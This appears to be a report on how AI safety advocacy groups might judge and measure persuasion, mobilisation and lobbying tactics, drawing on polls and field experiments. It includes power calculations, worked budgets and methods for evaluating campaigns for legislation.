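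Lobbyists may refuse to skip an important chair for the sake of an experiment, as the college lobbyist refused to skip party leaders. A small group has less reason to object, because it could not visit 99 chairs in one session anyway. It would lose little by choosing at random among the chairs it has no special reason to see first.

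## Whether the results carry over to AI policy

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings. A well-run experiment can be a poor guide to AI policy if any of the four is too different. In the Miami deep canvass, for example, the people were voters who answer surveys, the treatment was a conversation about transgender people, the outcome was their later survey answers, and the setting was a county with a new law on the subject. A canvass for federal licensing of AI developers would have a different treatment and setting, and the group running it would care about a different outcome, how legislators vote.

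Researchers can sometimes correct for differences between the people in an experiment and the people a campaign will reach by reweighting the results. Suppose a message moves opinion by 6 points among people who don't know where their party stands and by 1 point among people who do. If the experiment had equal numbers of each, the average effect was 3.5 points. If 80% of the people a new campaign will reach don't know their party's position, the expected effect is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 points. This works only because the experiment included both kinds of people. If everyone in an experiment heard about immigration, researchers can't reweight the results to estimate what a message about AI would have done.

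The direction of an effect usually carries over more easily than its size. An AI safety group can reasonably expect a clear argument for incident reporting to raise support for it, at least for a while. But to decide how much to spend, the group needs to know whether the gain is 4 points or 0.4.

### The case for expecting larger effects

Advocates can argue that AI is a better subject for persuasion than most. Their argument has five premises:

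1. AI policy has no settled party cue, so voters and legislators are free to judge a proposal on its merits.
2. Most people know little about AI policy, so information can change their opinions.
3. Enough people remain to be persuaded.
4. Opponents will not cancel the effect.
5. When opinion moves, legislators move with it.

If all five are true, a campaign for an AI bill should change more minds than a campaign for a Senate candidate, and the change should help the bill pass.

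### Whether AI has a party cue

Democratic and Republican voters give similar answers to general questions about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, they were two to six points apart on the main safety questions. The widest gap, over export controls, was 11 points. In a Fox News poll in May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

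Polls also disagree about which party voters trust more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. Two weeks later, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) had Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% had no opinion on which party was better on AI, compared with 4% to 6% for each of the six other issues. Many voters therefore seem not to have linked AI to a party yet.

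The best evidence against the premise is in *How new issues become polarized*, which reports a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, taken in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

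Only about 2% of invited legislators took part, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A comparison between groups that small has a margin of error of about 18 points. The survey could therefore have missed a moderate gap between the parties on whether to regulate, but the 29-point gap on formal regulation is probably real.

The same researchers studied debates over four AI laws in three states. They identified four things that can turn an AI bill into a partisan fight: how its sponsors define the problem, how strong a rule they propose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

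| Law | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Sponsors dropped a requirement to prove the software was free of bias and kept one to make its workings public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI review of job interview videos | Employers had to notify applicants and get their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the same law | Some employers had to report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
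| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Insurers opposed civil rights and consumer groups, in a debate about discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Six academics supported limits on police and schools, and only two witnesses opposed them | Some Republicans in favour |

The two Colorado votes came a year apart in the same legislature, so a bill's details seem to matter more than the fact that it concerns AI. However, the study covered only bills that became law, and all of these debates took place before ChatGPT was released.

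They also warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties vote for a light rule for opposite reasons. Democrats may see it as a first step, while Republicans may hope it will prevent a stronger rule. A unanimous vote for disclosure is therefore weak evidence that licensing would get votes from both parties. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist, found a similar division in a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi says that Democrats were more interested in consumer protection bills, while neither party clearly led on the others, many of which aimed at economic development.

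Voters may also divide by party once a proposal becomes specific. In the Fox News poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. But a new regulator, which all three federal proposals would create, may divide voters less than it divides legislators. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favour a federal agency for AI.

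In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 42% of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, but almost none were unsure about his performance overall. These voters may not know what Trump wants on AI, and a clear statement from him for or against a bill could quickly decide whether many of them support it.

If party leaders take opposite sides, the closest evidence on persuasion comes from the general-election experiments, where the average effect was close to zero. An AI safety group can make such a split less likely by starting with provisions that have fewer of the four triggers, such as incident reporting, and by asking academics to testify. But the provisions most likely to keep both parties' support may also be the weakest.

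### Whether information would change opinions

People's views on AI policy are probably not firm. Daron Shaw, who helps run the Fox News polls, says in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) that attitudes about AI regulation "remain fluid". In survey experiments, short texts about AI have moved answers by several points. Facts about Joe Biden persuaded voters in 2020 partly because he was the less familiar candidate.

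But people can be uninformed because they aren't interested. Kalla and Broockman suggest that voters late in an election have already kept the information they care to keep. AI has been in the news constantly in 2026, so the same may be true of many people who still know little about it. Viewers of the immigration advertisements learned a fact but their opinions hardly changed, so even successful teaching may not persuade people.

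Kalla and Broockman also cite research by Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus, who found that new information about the substance of a choice can change attitudes. Once people have that information, emphasising particular considerations has little effect. For an AI bill, this suggests explaining what the bill would require before spending money on slogans about why AI matters. If information doesn't move people either, an advocacy group should give up on persuading the general public and work with those who already agree.

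### How much room is left

Support for some AI policies is already so high that few people remain to be won over. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The most a campaign can gain is

gain in support = share who do not yet support the policy × share of them whom the campaign persuades

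If support for a policy starts at 86%, a campaign that persuades 5% of the remaining 14% raises support by 0.7 points. If support starts at 59%, the AI Policy Institute's figure for national-security testing of the most capable models, persuading 5% of the rest raises it by about 2 points. The real difference could be larger, because the people who still disagree when support is at 86% may also be harder to persuade.

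Persuasion has more room to change opinion on questions that involve a trade-off. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. The Change Research poll described earlier found a majority for stricter rules even with that trade-off, so the answer seems to depend on the wording. These are probably the questions on which a persuasive message can have the most effect, but also the ones on which a party cue is most likely to develop.

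### Whether opponents would cancel the effect

An experiment does not measure the effect of opponents' replies that reach the treatment and control groups alike. A campaign that did well in a test could therefore achieve much less in practice.

If an AI safety group's campaign raises support by 2 points but has a 50% chance of provoking a reply that lowers support by 3, the expected gain is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 points, although an experiment would measure a gain of 2. This calculation should include only replies that the campaign provokes. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation, would probably have spent most of its money in 2026 whatever safety groups did.

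Opposition was sometimes weak in the past. The two witnesses against Colorado's facial recognition bill came from a security trade association and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. An advocacy group can't count on weak opposition now. If funded opponents are likely to respond, the group has reason to choose less prominent bills and to campaign close to the vote, when they have less time to reply.

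An AI safety group can also look for allies in business. The bail insurance industry was the main force behind Idaho's law, because it feared losing customers if courts used software to release more defendants. Its trade association helped draft the bill and testified for it. The group might find similar partners in industries that AI threatens. But those partners would want rules that protect their own business, and they might have no interest in frontier models.

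### Whether legislators would follow

The New Mexico experiment is the best support for the last premise, since legislators who received poll results for their districts voted more in line with those results. The main objection is that legislators don't automatically know when opinion has changed. Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that lawmakers in both parties have trouble knowing what the public wants on AI.

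Recent history also counts against the premise that more public support would lead to legislation. Polls have found large majorities for AI safety standards since at least June, but Congress has not passed them. If 78% or 86% support was not enough, another 2 points are unlikely to make the difference. Something else must be holding legislation back, such as low issue priority, industry opposition, or leaders who won't schedule a vote. Quinnipiac's finding that 71% of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails doesn't rule out low priority, because it doesn't measure how AI ranks against other issues.

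If legislators don't respond to changes in opinion alone, an advocacy group largely wastes the money it spends on public persuasion unless it also shows legislators that opinion has changed. It could do that with district polls, calls from constituents or briefings.

### Why high agreement favours mobilisation

A campaign that asks existing supporters to contact their legislators doesn't need to change anyone's opinion. It therefore doesn't depend on the premise about information or the one about room to shift opinion, and high agreement helps it because there are more people to ask.

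If 86% of 10,000 adults support safety standards, and 1% of supporters will write to a legislator when asked, then asking the 8,600 existing supporters produces 86 letters. Persuading 5% of the other 1,400 adds 70 supporters, and asking them produces less than one letter. The 1% and 5% are invented, but persuasion would have to be far more effective, or new supporters far more active, to reverse the result.

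A British experiment shows that such requests can work on a large scale. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues studied the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit. In July 2019, the campaign emailed a random 80% of 119,362 supporters whose members of Parliament (MPs) had not backed a referendum. Within three days, 3.4% of those emailed had used the campaign's website to write to their MP, compared with 0.1% of the others. This produced about 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or nearly ten per MP.

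The campaign could not see messages people sent by other means. But traffic on the main independent website for contacting MPs didn't change, so most of the messages were probably new. Telling supporters that their MP disagreed with them, or that time was running out, made no difference on average, though previous donors were more likely to write when told that their MP disagreed.

All of these people had signed up with the campaign, so an AI safety group should expect a much lower response rate from members of the public who merely agree with it in a poll. But Brexit was one of the most divisive issues in British politics and supporters still responded, so mobilisation may keep working even if AI becomes a partisan issue.

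Advocates of persuasion can fairly reply that nobody knows whether today's support would survive a serious campaign against it. The AI Policy Institute attached counter-arguments to its main questions and still found majorities for standards, but a sentence in a survey is much weaker than months of advertising. The Politico poll suggests that the argument about falling behind could substantially reduce support. If opponents could cut support from 86% to 60%, a message that prevented half of the loss would save 13 points, far more than the 0.7 points that persuading new people could add.

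No experiment described here has measured support for an AI bill after people heard sustained campaigns from both sides. Until one does, mobilisation is the better use of most of a group's money, but it would be sensible to spend some on finding out how supporters respond to the best opposing arguments.

### Countries with parliamentary systems

American results on legislators probably carry over less well to countries such as Britain, where MPs usually vote with their party and the government controls most of the agenda. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues did not measure whether the messages changed any MP's vote. They cite an earlier experiment in which British MPs replied to 91% of emails. Another experiment, reported in *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate*, found little evidence that MPs reply differently depending on whether a constituent agrees with their party. But an MP can reply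 politely and then vote as the party instructs. A British AI safety group might therefore use constituents' letters to get backbench MPs to raise the issue with ministers, and judge the campaign by what the ministers do.

The effect of canvassing on turnout also varies between countries. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe* found an average effect of 0.78 percentage points across nine experiments in six European countries, and also reports two Danish experiments that found no effect. *Is it worth doorknocking* cites this average, which is well below the American average of 2.5 points among people reached. But *Door-to-door canvassing in the European elections* found that visits by Swedish Social Democrats in 2014 raised turnout by 3.6 points, mainly among occasional and first-time voters. A group outside the United States should treat the American figure as optimistic and run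 its own test if it can.

### Predictions for each tactic

The table gives a plausible range for each tactic's effect if an AI safety group used it in the United States. Nobody has measured these effects for AI policy, so every range, reason and confidence rating is an inference. Each range starts from the most similar experiment and allows for the difference described, but it wasn't calculated with a formula.

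| Tactic | Nearest experiment | Plausible range for AI policy | Reason to expect more or less | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing supporters to ask them to write to legislators | People's Vote: 3.4% wrote | Inference: 1% to 4% write | Less, because AI may feel less urgent than Brexit did | Medium |
| Constituents' calls to state legislators | Michigan: 12 points more support | Inference: 0 to 10 points | Less, because small experiments tend to overstate effects | Low |
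| Constituents' calls to Congress | Michigan, as above | Inference: 0 to 3 points | Less, because Congress gets far more messages and party leaders are more involved | Very low |
| District polls delivered before a vote | New Mexico: votes closer to district opinion | Inference: some movement, size unknown | Less, if legislators distrust a poll that advocates paid for | Low |
| Briefings by trusted legislative staff | Veterans bills: 5.4 points more cosponsorship | Inference: 0 to 5 points | Less, because many other groups lobby on AI | Low |
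| Briefings by the group's own lobbyist | Veterans and education: no detectable effect | Inference: 0 to 2 points | More, if legislators lack technical help | Low |
| Mailed guides on a ballot measure | Oregon: about 2 points | Inference: 0.5 to 2.5 points | Less, if a mailing on one subject looks like advocacy | Medium |
| Television advertising for a bill | Immigration: little effect, gone within a day | Inference: 0 to 1 point after a week | More, because AI policy is less familiar than immigration | Medium |
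| Deep canvassing | Immigrants: about 4 points | Inference: 0 to 3 points after four months | Less, because AI risk has no group of people to sympathise with | Low |
| A chatbot that is open about its aim | British issues: 9.4 points on a 100-point scale | Inference: 2 to 6 scale points at first | Less, because disclosure halved the effect in one study | Low |
| Persuading voters near a general election | Candidates: 0.13 points | Inference: 0 to 0.5 points | About the same, because party labels are on the ballot | High |
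| Persuading voters in a primary | Candidates: about 1.2 points | Inference: 0 to 2 points | Less, if few voters choose a candidate because of AI | Low |
| Canvassing infrequent voters to raise turnout | American elections: 0.8 to 1.4 points | Inference: 0.5 to 1.5 points | About the same, but Mann and Haenschen found smaller effects in busy elections | Medium |

If the parties took clear, opposing positions on AI, the ranges for television, deep canvassing and calls to legislators should move toward zero. The ranges for emailing supporters and raising turnout should change much less, because neither tactic requires anyone to disagree with their party.

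## How an advocacy group can measure its own effect

An AI safety group can run its own experiments instead of relying on predictions from other topics. A design published in 2017 has made this affordable for tactics aimed at voters. Experiments on legislators are less precise because there are so few legislators, and judging a campaign for a single federal law requires other methods.

### A panel of voters and a placebo visit

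Suppose a group wants to know whether its canvass increases support for independent testing of advanced AI models. It could canvass a random half of the voters on a list and then phone everyone. But most people won't be home when the canvasser calls, and fewer than one in ten will answer a phone survey. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, calculate that a reasonably precise test of this kind could cost over $1 million. The canvassing experiments in Miami and with Working America used a cheaper design:

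1. The researchers mail letters to randomly chosen registered voters, inviting them to an online survey on many subjects. The survey includes several questions about AI policy and asks for an email address.
2. They randomly assign the people who answer to either a conversation about AI or a placebo conversation about something unrelated, such as recycling.
3. Canvassers visit both groups. They confirm that they have the right person and record the contact before starting either script.
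4. The researchers email everyone the canvassers reached, in both groups, and invite them to a second survey about a week later and a third after several months.
5. They compare the answers of people who had the AI conversation with those of people who had the placebo conversation.

The order of events in step 3 matters because if canvassers recorded a contact only after the conversation, people who shut the door on hearing about AI would be missing from one group and not the other.

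The surveys should also be run under a different name from the canvass, so that people don't give the answers they think the canvasser would like. In the Los Angeles experiment on abortion described earlier, the University of California, Berkeley, ran the surveys, and volunteers from the LGBT Center made the visits. That experiment found no effect, which suggests that people surveyed this way don't change their answers to please the researchers.

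### What each step saves

The placebo saves money because researchers need to survey only the people canvassers reached. Without it, they can't tell which people in the control group would have opened the door, so they have to survey everyone in both groups. Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable protocols offer efficient design for field experiments*, compared the placebo design with alternatives such as matching people in pairs, and found it more efficient under some conditions. The placebo always reduces the number of surveys, but it reduces the number of visits only if canvassers reach less than half their list.

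The first survey saves money in two ways. People's earlier answers help predict their later ones, so the researchers can detect a smaller change with the same number of respondents. The first survey also identifies people who are likely to answer the next one. About 7% of the voters Broockman and colleagues contacted for the first time responded, but 75% of those who had completed one online survey completed another.

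Asking several questions and combining the answers into an index makes the first survey much more useful. People often answer a single question slightly differently from one month to the next even if their views haven't changed. In the abortion experiment, earlier answers explained about 25% of the variation in a typical single question, but 81% in an index. Long surveys are cheaper online because there is no interviewer to pay.

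The formulas and example prices in the 2017 article give the following costs for one canvassing experiment with two follow-up surveys. Each row adds one step to the design in the row above.

| Design | Cost of visits and surveys |
|---|---|
| Phone surveys after the canvass, one question | $1,006,000 |
| With a placebo conversation | $363,000 |
| With a survey before the canvass | $170,000 |
| With online surveys instead of phone surveys | $79,000 |
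| With an index of several questions | $20,000 |

The savings depend on combining the steps. A phone survey before the canvass would, alone, lower the cost only to about $768,000. The design can also be adapted to a mailing. A placebo doesn't help there, because nobody can see who opens an envelope, but the other steps still reduced the cost by about three quarters in the article's example.

Because researchers need to contact fewer people, the experiment is also less likely to influence a real election. In Los Angeles, volunteers spoke to about 450 voters, while the older design would have required conversations with about 46,000 for the same precision.

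This design makes the sample less representative. The Los Angeles researchers mailed 42,624 voters, of whom 1,982 completed the first survey, 699 came to the door and 566 answered the first follow-up. People who answer online surveys tend to be somewhat more educated and politically active than other voters. The result applies to people who both answer surveys and open the door, so a group should be cautious about extending it to everyone else.

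### How many people a test needs

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would probably find. "Probably" usually means 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. J-PAL's *Power calculations* gives the standard formulas. For two groups of equal size, with everyone reached,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − R²) ÷ effect²

The 1.96 means that a tactic with no effect will appear to have one in 5% of studies, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. SD is the standard deviation of the answers (50 points for an evenly split yes-or-no question). R² is the share of the variation in those answers that earlier answers explain.

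To detect an effect of 2 points without an earlier survey, a group needs

2 × 2.8² × 50² ÷ 2² = 9,800 people per group

If an earlier survey explains 80% of the variation (R² = 0.8), the required number of people in each group falls from 9,800 to 1,960. If canvassers reach only 25% of their list and there is no placebo, an effect of 2 points on those reached becomes a difference of 0.5 points between the groups. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so it rises to 9,800 ÷ 0.25², or about 157,000 people in each group.

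| Design | People to survey afterwards, per group |
|---|---|
| Everyone reached, no earlier survey | 9,800 |
| Everyone reached, earlier survey explains 80% | 1,960 |
| 25% reached, no placebo, no earlier survey | 157,000 |
| 25% reached, placebo, earlier survey explains 80% | 1,960 (from 7,840 people on the list) |

Earlier answers can realistically explain 80% of the variation in an index, but not in most single questions. If they explain only 25%, the 1,960 becomes 7,350. The group should therefore use an index as its main outcome. An effect of 2 points is equivalent to 0.04 standard deviations on that index. The group should also ask a yes-or-no question about its bill, to get a rougher count of how many supporters it gained.

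A group may be tempted to choose an effect size that makes the experiment affordable. IPA's *Sample size power*, a guide from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, advises choosing the smallest effect that would make the programme worth its cost. For a canvass, that is

smallest worthwhile effect = cost per conversation ÷ most the group would pay per lasting supporter

At Down Home's cost of $33 per conversation, a group willing to pay $825 for each supporter it gains needs an effect of at least 4 percentage points. A group willing to pay $1,650 needs only 2 points, but its experiment would need four times as many people to detect an effect that small.

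### A worked budget

This budget is for an experiment that can detect an effect of 4 points, or 0.08 standard deviations on an index. It uses the example prices and response rates from Broockman and colleagues and assumes that an earlier survey explains 80% of the variation.

| Item | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Letters inviting voters to the first survey, at $0.35 | 75,000 | $26,250 |
| Attempted visits to the 7% who complete it, at $3 | 5,250 | $15,750 |
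| First follow-up, completed by 75% of the 1,312 people reached, at $5 | 984 | $4,920 |
| Second follow-up after four months, at $5 | 984 | $4,920 |
| Total | | $51,840 |

The 984 people who answer form two groups of 492, just above the 490 the formula requires. The budget leaves out staff time, canvasser training and the voter list. Its prices date from about 2016, and Down Home's $4.20 per knock in 2024 was 40% higher than the $3 used here. If the other prices have also risen 40%, the total would be about $73,000.

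Suppose the AI conversation has a measured effect of 4 points after four months. At Down Home's prices, that is $825 per lasting supporter. The experiment's margin of error is about 2.8 points, so the true effect could be from 1.2 to 6.8 points, and the cost from $485 to $2,750. The group would know that the canvass probably works, but not whether it is good value. A larger experiment would narrow the range, but it is worth paying for only if the group plans to spend far more on canvassing than on the test.

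The group should base its decision on the four-month survey, because early effects can fade, as they did in several of the campaigns that Kalla and Broockman followed. The first follow-up is still useful because it can show whether a conversation never worked or had an effect that faded, and these problems need different changes to the script.

### Experiments on legislators

Nobody can recruit more legislators by sending more letters. If a group briefs a random half of a 148-member legislature, and about half the members would vote for the bill anyway, the minimum detectable effect is

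2.8 × 50 × √(2 ÷ 74) ≈ 23 points

Few lobbying tactics are likely to have an effect that large. If the true effect were 5 points, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant result only about 9% of the time. A significant positive result would have to be at least 16 points, so it would exaggerate the effect at least threefold.

The main solution is to run the same experiment in several states and combine the results. Earlier votes can also replace a first survey. The table is calculated as if earlier votes explain half of the variation in votes on the new bill, but the true share could be higher or lower.

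| Legislators in the experiment | Minimum detectable effect, in points | With earlier votes as a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 148 (one legislature) | 23 | 16 |
| 740 (five similar legislatures) | 10 | 7 |
| 1,480 (ten similar legislatures) | 7 | 5 |
| 7,300 (nearly every state legislator) | 3.3 | 2.3 |

To get a meaningful average across states, the group should use similar briefings on similar bills, such as each state's incident-reporting bill. It should compare legislators only with others in the same chamber before combining the states, because legislatures differ in ways that affect the results. For example, Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* that legislators in well-resourced legislatures engaged much more with the study's emails about AI.

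Within each chamber, the group can pair legislators who have the same party and similar voting records, then flip a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the briefing. Pairing prevents chance from putting far more of the likely supporters among either the briefed or the unbriefed legislators. It uses much of the same information as the adjustment for earlier votes, so a group that does both shouldn't expect the full benefit of each.

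A lobbyist who can't brief half the chamber can still run an experiment. Briefing 30% of the 148 members instead of 50% raises the minimum detectable effect only from 23 to about 25 points. Before the random draw, the lobbyist should exclude any legislators they insist on meeting, rather than move them into the briefing group afterwards.

### Cosponsorship, meetings and votes

A bill may never come to a vote, and when it does, party leaders may have already settled the result. Cosponsorship can be measured earlier, and because it is uncommon, a change in it is easier to detect. If 10% of legislators would cosponsor a bill anyway, the standard deviation is 30 points, compared with 50 for an evenly split vote, and the minimum detectable effect with 148 legislators falls from 23 to about 14 points.

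A group with several bills can detect smaller effects by randomising which bills it discusses with each legislator, as in Zelizer's experiment on veterans policy. It can then compare each legislator's responses to the bills it discussed with the same legislator's responses to the others. Judging by its margin of error, that experiment could detect an effect of about 6 points with 76 legislators. If the same legislators had been studied on a single vote, the effect would have had to be about 32 points to be detected.

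A group needs to balance the bills as well as the legislators. If it discusses each bill with the same number of legislators, it could avoid the imbalance that inflated the staffer's raw result in the follow-up by Camp and colleagues.

Meetings are harder to interpret. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) notes that counting fact sheets or visits to policymakers is necessary but may reveal little about whether they influence what policymakers think or do. A meeting that the group requested is part of its own effort, but a legislator's office is responding if it later asks for another meeting or for help with an amendment. The group can compare how often these requests come from legislators who did and didn't get the first briefing.

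Suppose a briefing costs $300, including preparation, and has the 5.4-percentage-point effect on cosponsorship that Zelizer found. Each additional cosponsor then costs $300 ÷ 0.054, or about $5,600. The uncertainty in Zelizer's estimate gives a range from about $3,100 to $27,000. Gaining a cosponsor is worth less than gaining a vote if the legislator would have voted for the bill anyway, so the group should report the cost per additional cosponsor and the cost per additional vote separately.

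### When legislators talk to each other

As in the New Mexico poll experiment, legislators may share what they learn with colleagues in the control group, which would hide part of the effect. Larger samples don't solve this problem, known as spillover.

One way to deal with information spreading between legislators is to randomise whole groups of those who are likely to talk to each other, such as those who share an office. Another is to vary the share of members who get the briefing. An advocacy group working in ten legislatures could randomly choose five in which to brief a quarter of the members and brief three quarters in the other five. If members who got no briefing were more supportive in the second set, the information had probably spread. But with only ten legislatures, this comparison would detect only a large spillover.

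Effects can also carry over from one year to the next. When Camp and colleagues repeated their education experiment, 180 of the 206 legislators had already been in the first one. Combining the two years as separate tests required assuming that the first emails had no lingering effect. A group that wants to repeat an experiment should record everyone's earlier assignment so it can compare people lobbied once, twice and never.

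### Randomising districts or launch dates

A group can't show a billboard or a local news story to one neighbour and hide it from the next. It can randomise whole districts instead, but people in the same district tend to have similar opinions, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. J-PAL adjusts for this by multiplying the required sample by

1 + (people surveyed per district − 1) × ICC

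The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike people in the same district are, from 0 (no more alike than people chosen at random) to 1 (identical). Suppose the ICC is 0.02 and the group can afford to survey 10,000 people. The minimum detectable effect is 6.8 points if it surveys 250 people in each of 40 districts, but 3.9 points if it surveys 50 people in each of 200 districts. A group should therefore usually add districts before it adds more people per district.

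Advocates who don't want to leave any district out can randomise the order in which districts get the campaign, as Rick Perry's campaign did with television markets in Texas. If supporters in 60 districts are going to call their legislators, the group could start 20 districts each week for three weeks and count new cosponsors every week. During the first two weeks, it can compare districts that have started with those that have not.

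The comparison ends once calls have started in every district, so this method is poor at measuring lasting effects. It also fails if the vote comes sooner than expected or if legislators hear about the calls before their own district's turn.

### Registration, publication and outside help

A group that measures ten outcomes has a good chance of finding one that looks favourable by luck. It can guard against this by publicly registering its plan before it sees any results. The plan should name the main outcome, the date of measurement, the number of people in the study and the method of analysis. It should also give the smallest effect that would justify continuing the tactic, so that the group can't explain away a disappointing result.

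If groups don't publish null results, others may repeat their mistakes, and the few lucky successes among small experiments will become the only evidence. Suppose 11 groups each test a briefing on 148 legislators, and the true effect is 5 points. On average about one group will get a significant result, and if only that group publishes, everyone else will believe that briefings move votes by 16 points or more.

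Advocates may worry that a published failure will embarrass them or their contacts. Camp and colleagues dealt with this by not naming the two states or the lobbyists. A funder can help by promising in advance that a null result won't hurt the group's chances of another grant.

Outside evaluators make a favourable result more believable, and they don't always cost much. Kalla and Broockman worked for Working America as unpaid consultants and published results showing that most of its persuasion before the general election had failed. The NARAL Pro-Choice America Foundation supported the research on the abortion canvass, and the null result was also published. In both cases the researchers gained data from a real campaign. An AI safety group could likewise offer academics its campaign data in return for an evaluation, with a written agreement that they may publish whatever they find.

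### What AI policy groups have tested

No AI policy group appears to have published a field experiment measuring its own effect on voters' opinions or legislators' positions. Some may have run one without publishing it, since advocacy groups often keep their results private. The closest published example is the 2021 experiment in which an AI think tank emailed state legislators. It was pre-registered, according to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, but measured only clicks and webinar attendance.

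Other groups have tested messages without measuring a campaign's effect. In *An Update On The Campaign For AI Safety Dot Org*, Nik Samoylov describes survey tests of billboards and a radio advertisement that ran for a month in Cairns, Australia. The group asked its readers whether the advertisement was good. It could instead have chosen the city at random from several similar ones and surveyed residents in all of them, though it would have needed many cities to detect a small effect.

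*Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who communicate about AI safety are "largely guessing" and have no shared place for evidence. A few groups could begin to fix this by running the same experiment in different states and pooling the results, so that no group would need a sample large enough to settle the question alone.

### Judging a campaign for one federal law

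Some researchers think experiments have little to offer advocates. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Teles and Schmitt (2011) argue that the tools used to evaluate services such as job training are "almost wholly unhelpful" for advocacy. Their main example compares the US campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Supporters of both spent years building coalitions, funding research and winning over businesses. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They suggest the difference may have been mostly luck.

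They also argue that tactics stop working once opponents adapt to them or everyone copies them. Phone calls to Congress, for example, were once persuasive evidence of mass support but became nearly useless when every group organised them. Meeting an interim goal can also be a misleading sign of progress, because a small early law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or alert the opposition.

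Teles and Schmitt are right that an experiment can't measure a group's effect on a single federal law, because there is nothing to randomise. But their argument doesn't hold for advocacy in general, since researchers have randomised briefings, emails and constituents' calls on real bills. Their point that tactics become less effective over time is a reason to repeat experiments every few years, not to avoid them.

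They propose that funders instead judge organisations rather than projects. A funder should back many different bets, assess them together over a long period, and ask whether each organisation can adapt and whether others in its field trust it. They say the Sandler Family Supporting Foundation worked this way when it helped create the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and ProPublica, a news organisation. Staff at many conservative foundations spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote, instead of asking them for reports full of statistics.

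This approach suits a funder with knowledgeable staff and many grants. But a funder that sees only a few major victories in a decade will find it hard to tell good judgement from luck. Teles and Schmitt themselves warn that competitors may judge an organisation too harshly and friends too generously. A funder of AI safety groups would have both problems, because the field is small and many of its members know one another.

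*Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014) uses a business advocacy programme in Tanzania to argue for a more systematic approach. It argues that evaluators can study both the process and the results of advocacy in ways that support learning and accountability. A group working on a federal AI bill could trace how its work may have influenced the bill, test rival explanations and compare events with forecasts.

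### Tracing how a decision was made

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision from dated drafts, emails, calendars and interviews, and checking whether each step happened as the group's account predicts. Some of this evidence is much more informative than the rest. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a senator took a clause on incident reporting from an AI safety group. The probabilities below are invented.

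| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the clause came from the group | Chance of seeing it otherwise | Updated chance that the clause came from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senator publicly thanks the group | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| The bill repeats an unusual mistake from the group's draft | 40% | 2% | 83% |

A legislator's thanks are weak evidence that an advocacy group influenced them, because politicians thank many supporters. It is much stronger evidence if the legislator repeats a mistake from the group's own materials, since few other sources would have produced it. The group should therefore keep dated copies of everything it sends to legislators.

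Even the mistake would show only where the wording came from. The senator might have included a similar clause without the group's help, so the evaluator also has to consider rival explanations and what each would predict:

- If the senator already wanted the clause, it should appear in earlier drafts or speeches.
- If another group was responsible, its meetings and draft text should come before the change.
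- If a serious AI incident prompted the clause, legislators who had no contact with the group should have proposed similar ones at about the same time.
- If party leaders traded the clause for something else, their staff should remember the negotiation, and other parts of the bill should have changed with it.

The evaluator should interview opponents and staff who didn't work with the group, since allies have reasons to give it too much credit. If several explanations for the outcome are partly true, the evaluator can conclude that the group contributed but not how much.

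### Forecasts written in advance

After a bill passes, its success can look inevitable, and everyone involved can claim to have contributed. A group can limit this by asking outside forecasters, before its campaign begins, how likely the bill is to reach each stage without the campaign. The stages might include a committee hearing, a floor vote and passage by a certain date. The group should save the forecasts where it can't edit them.

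One forecast is weak evidence of a campaign's effect, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. A set of forecasts is more useful. Suppose forecasters give each of ten committees a 20% chance of holding a hearing on AI safety without the campaign, and five of them hold one. If the forecasts were accurate and the committees independent, five or more would have held hearings without the campaign only about 3% of the time.

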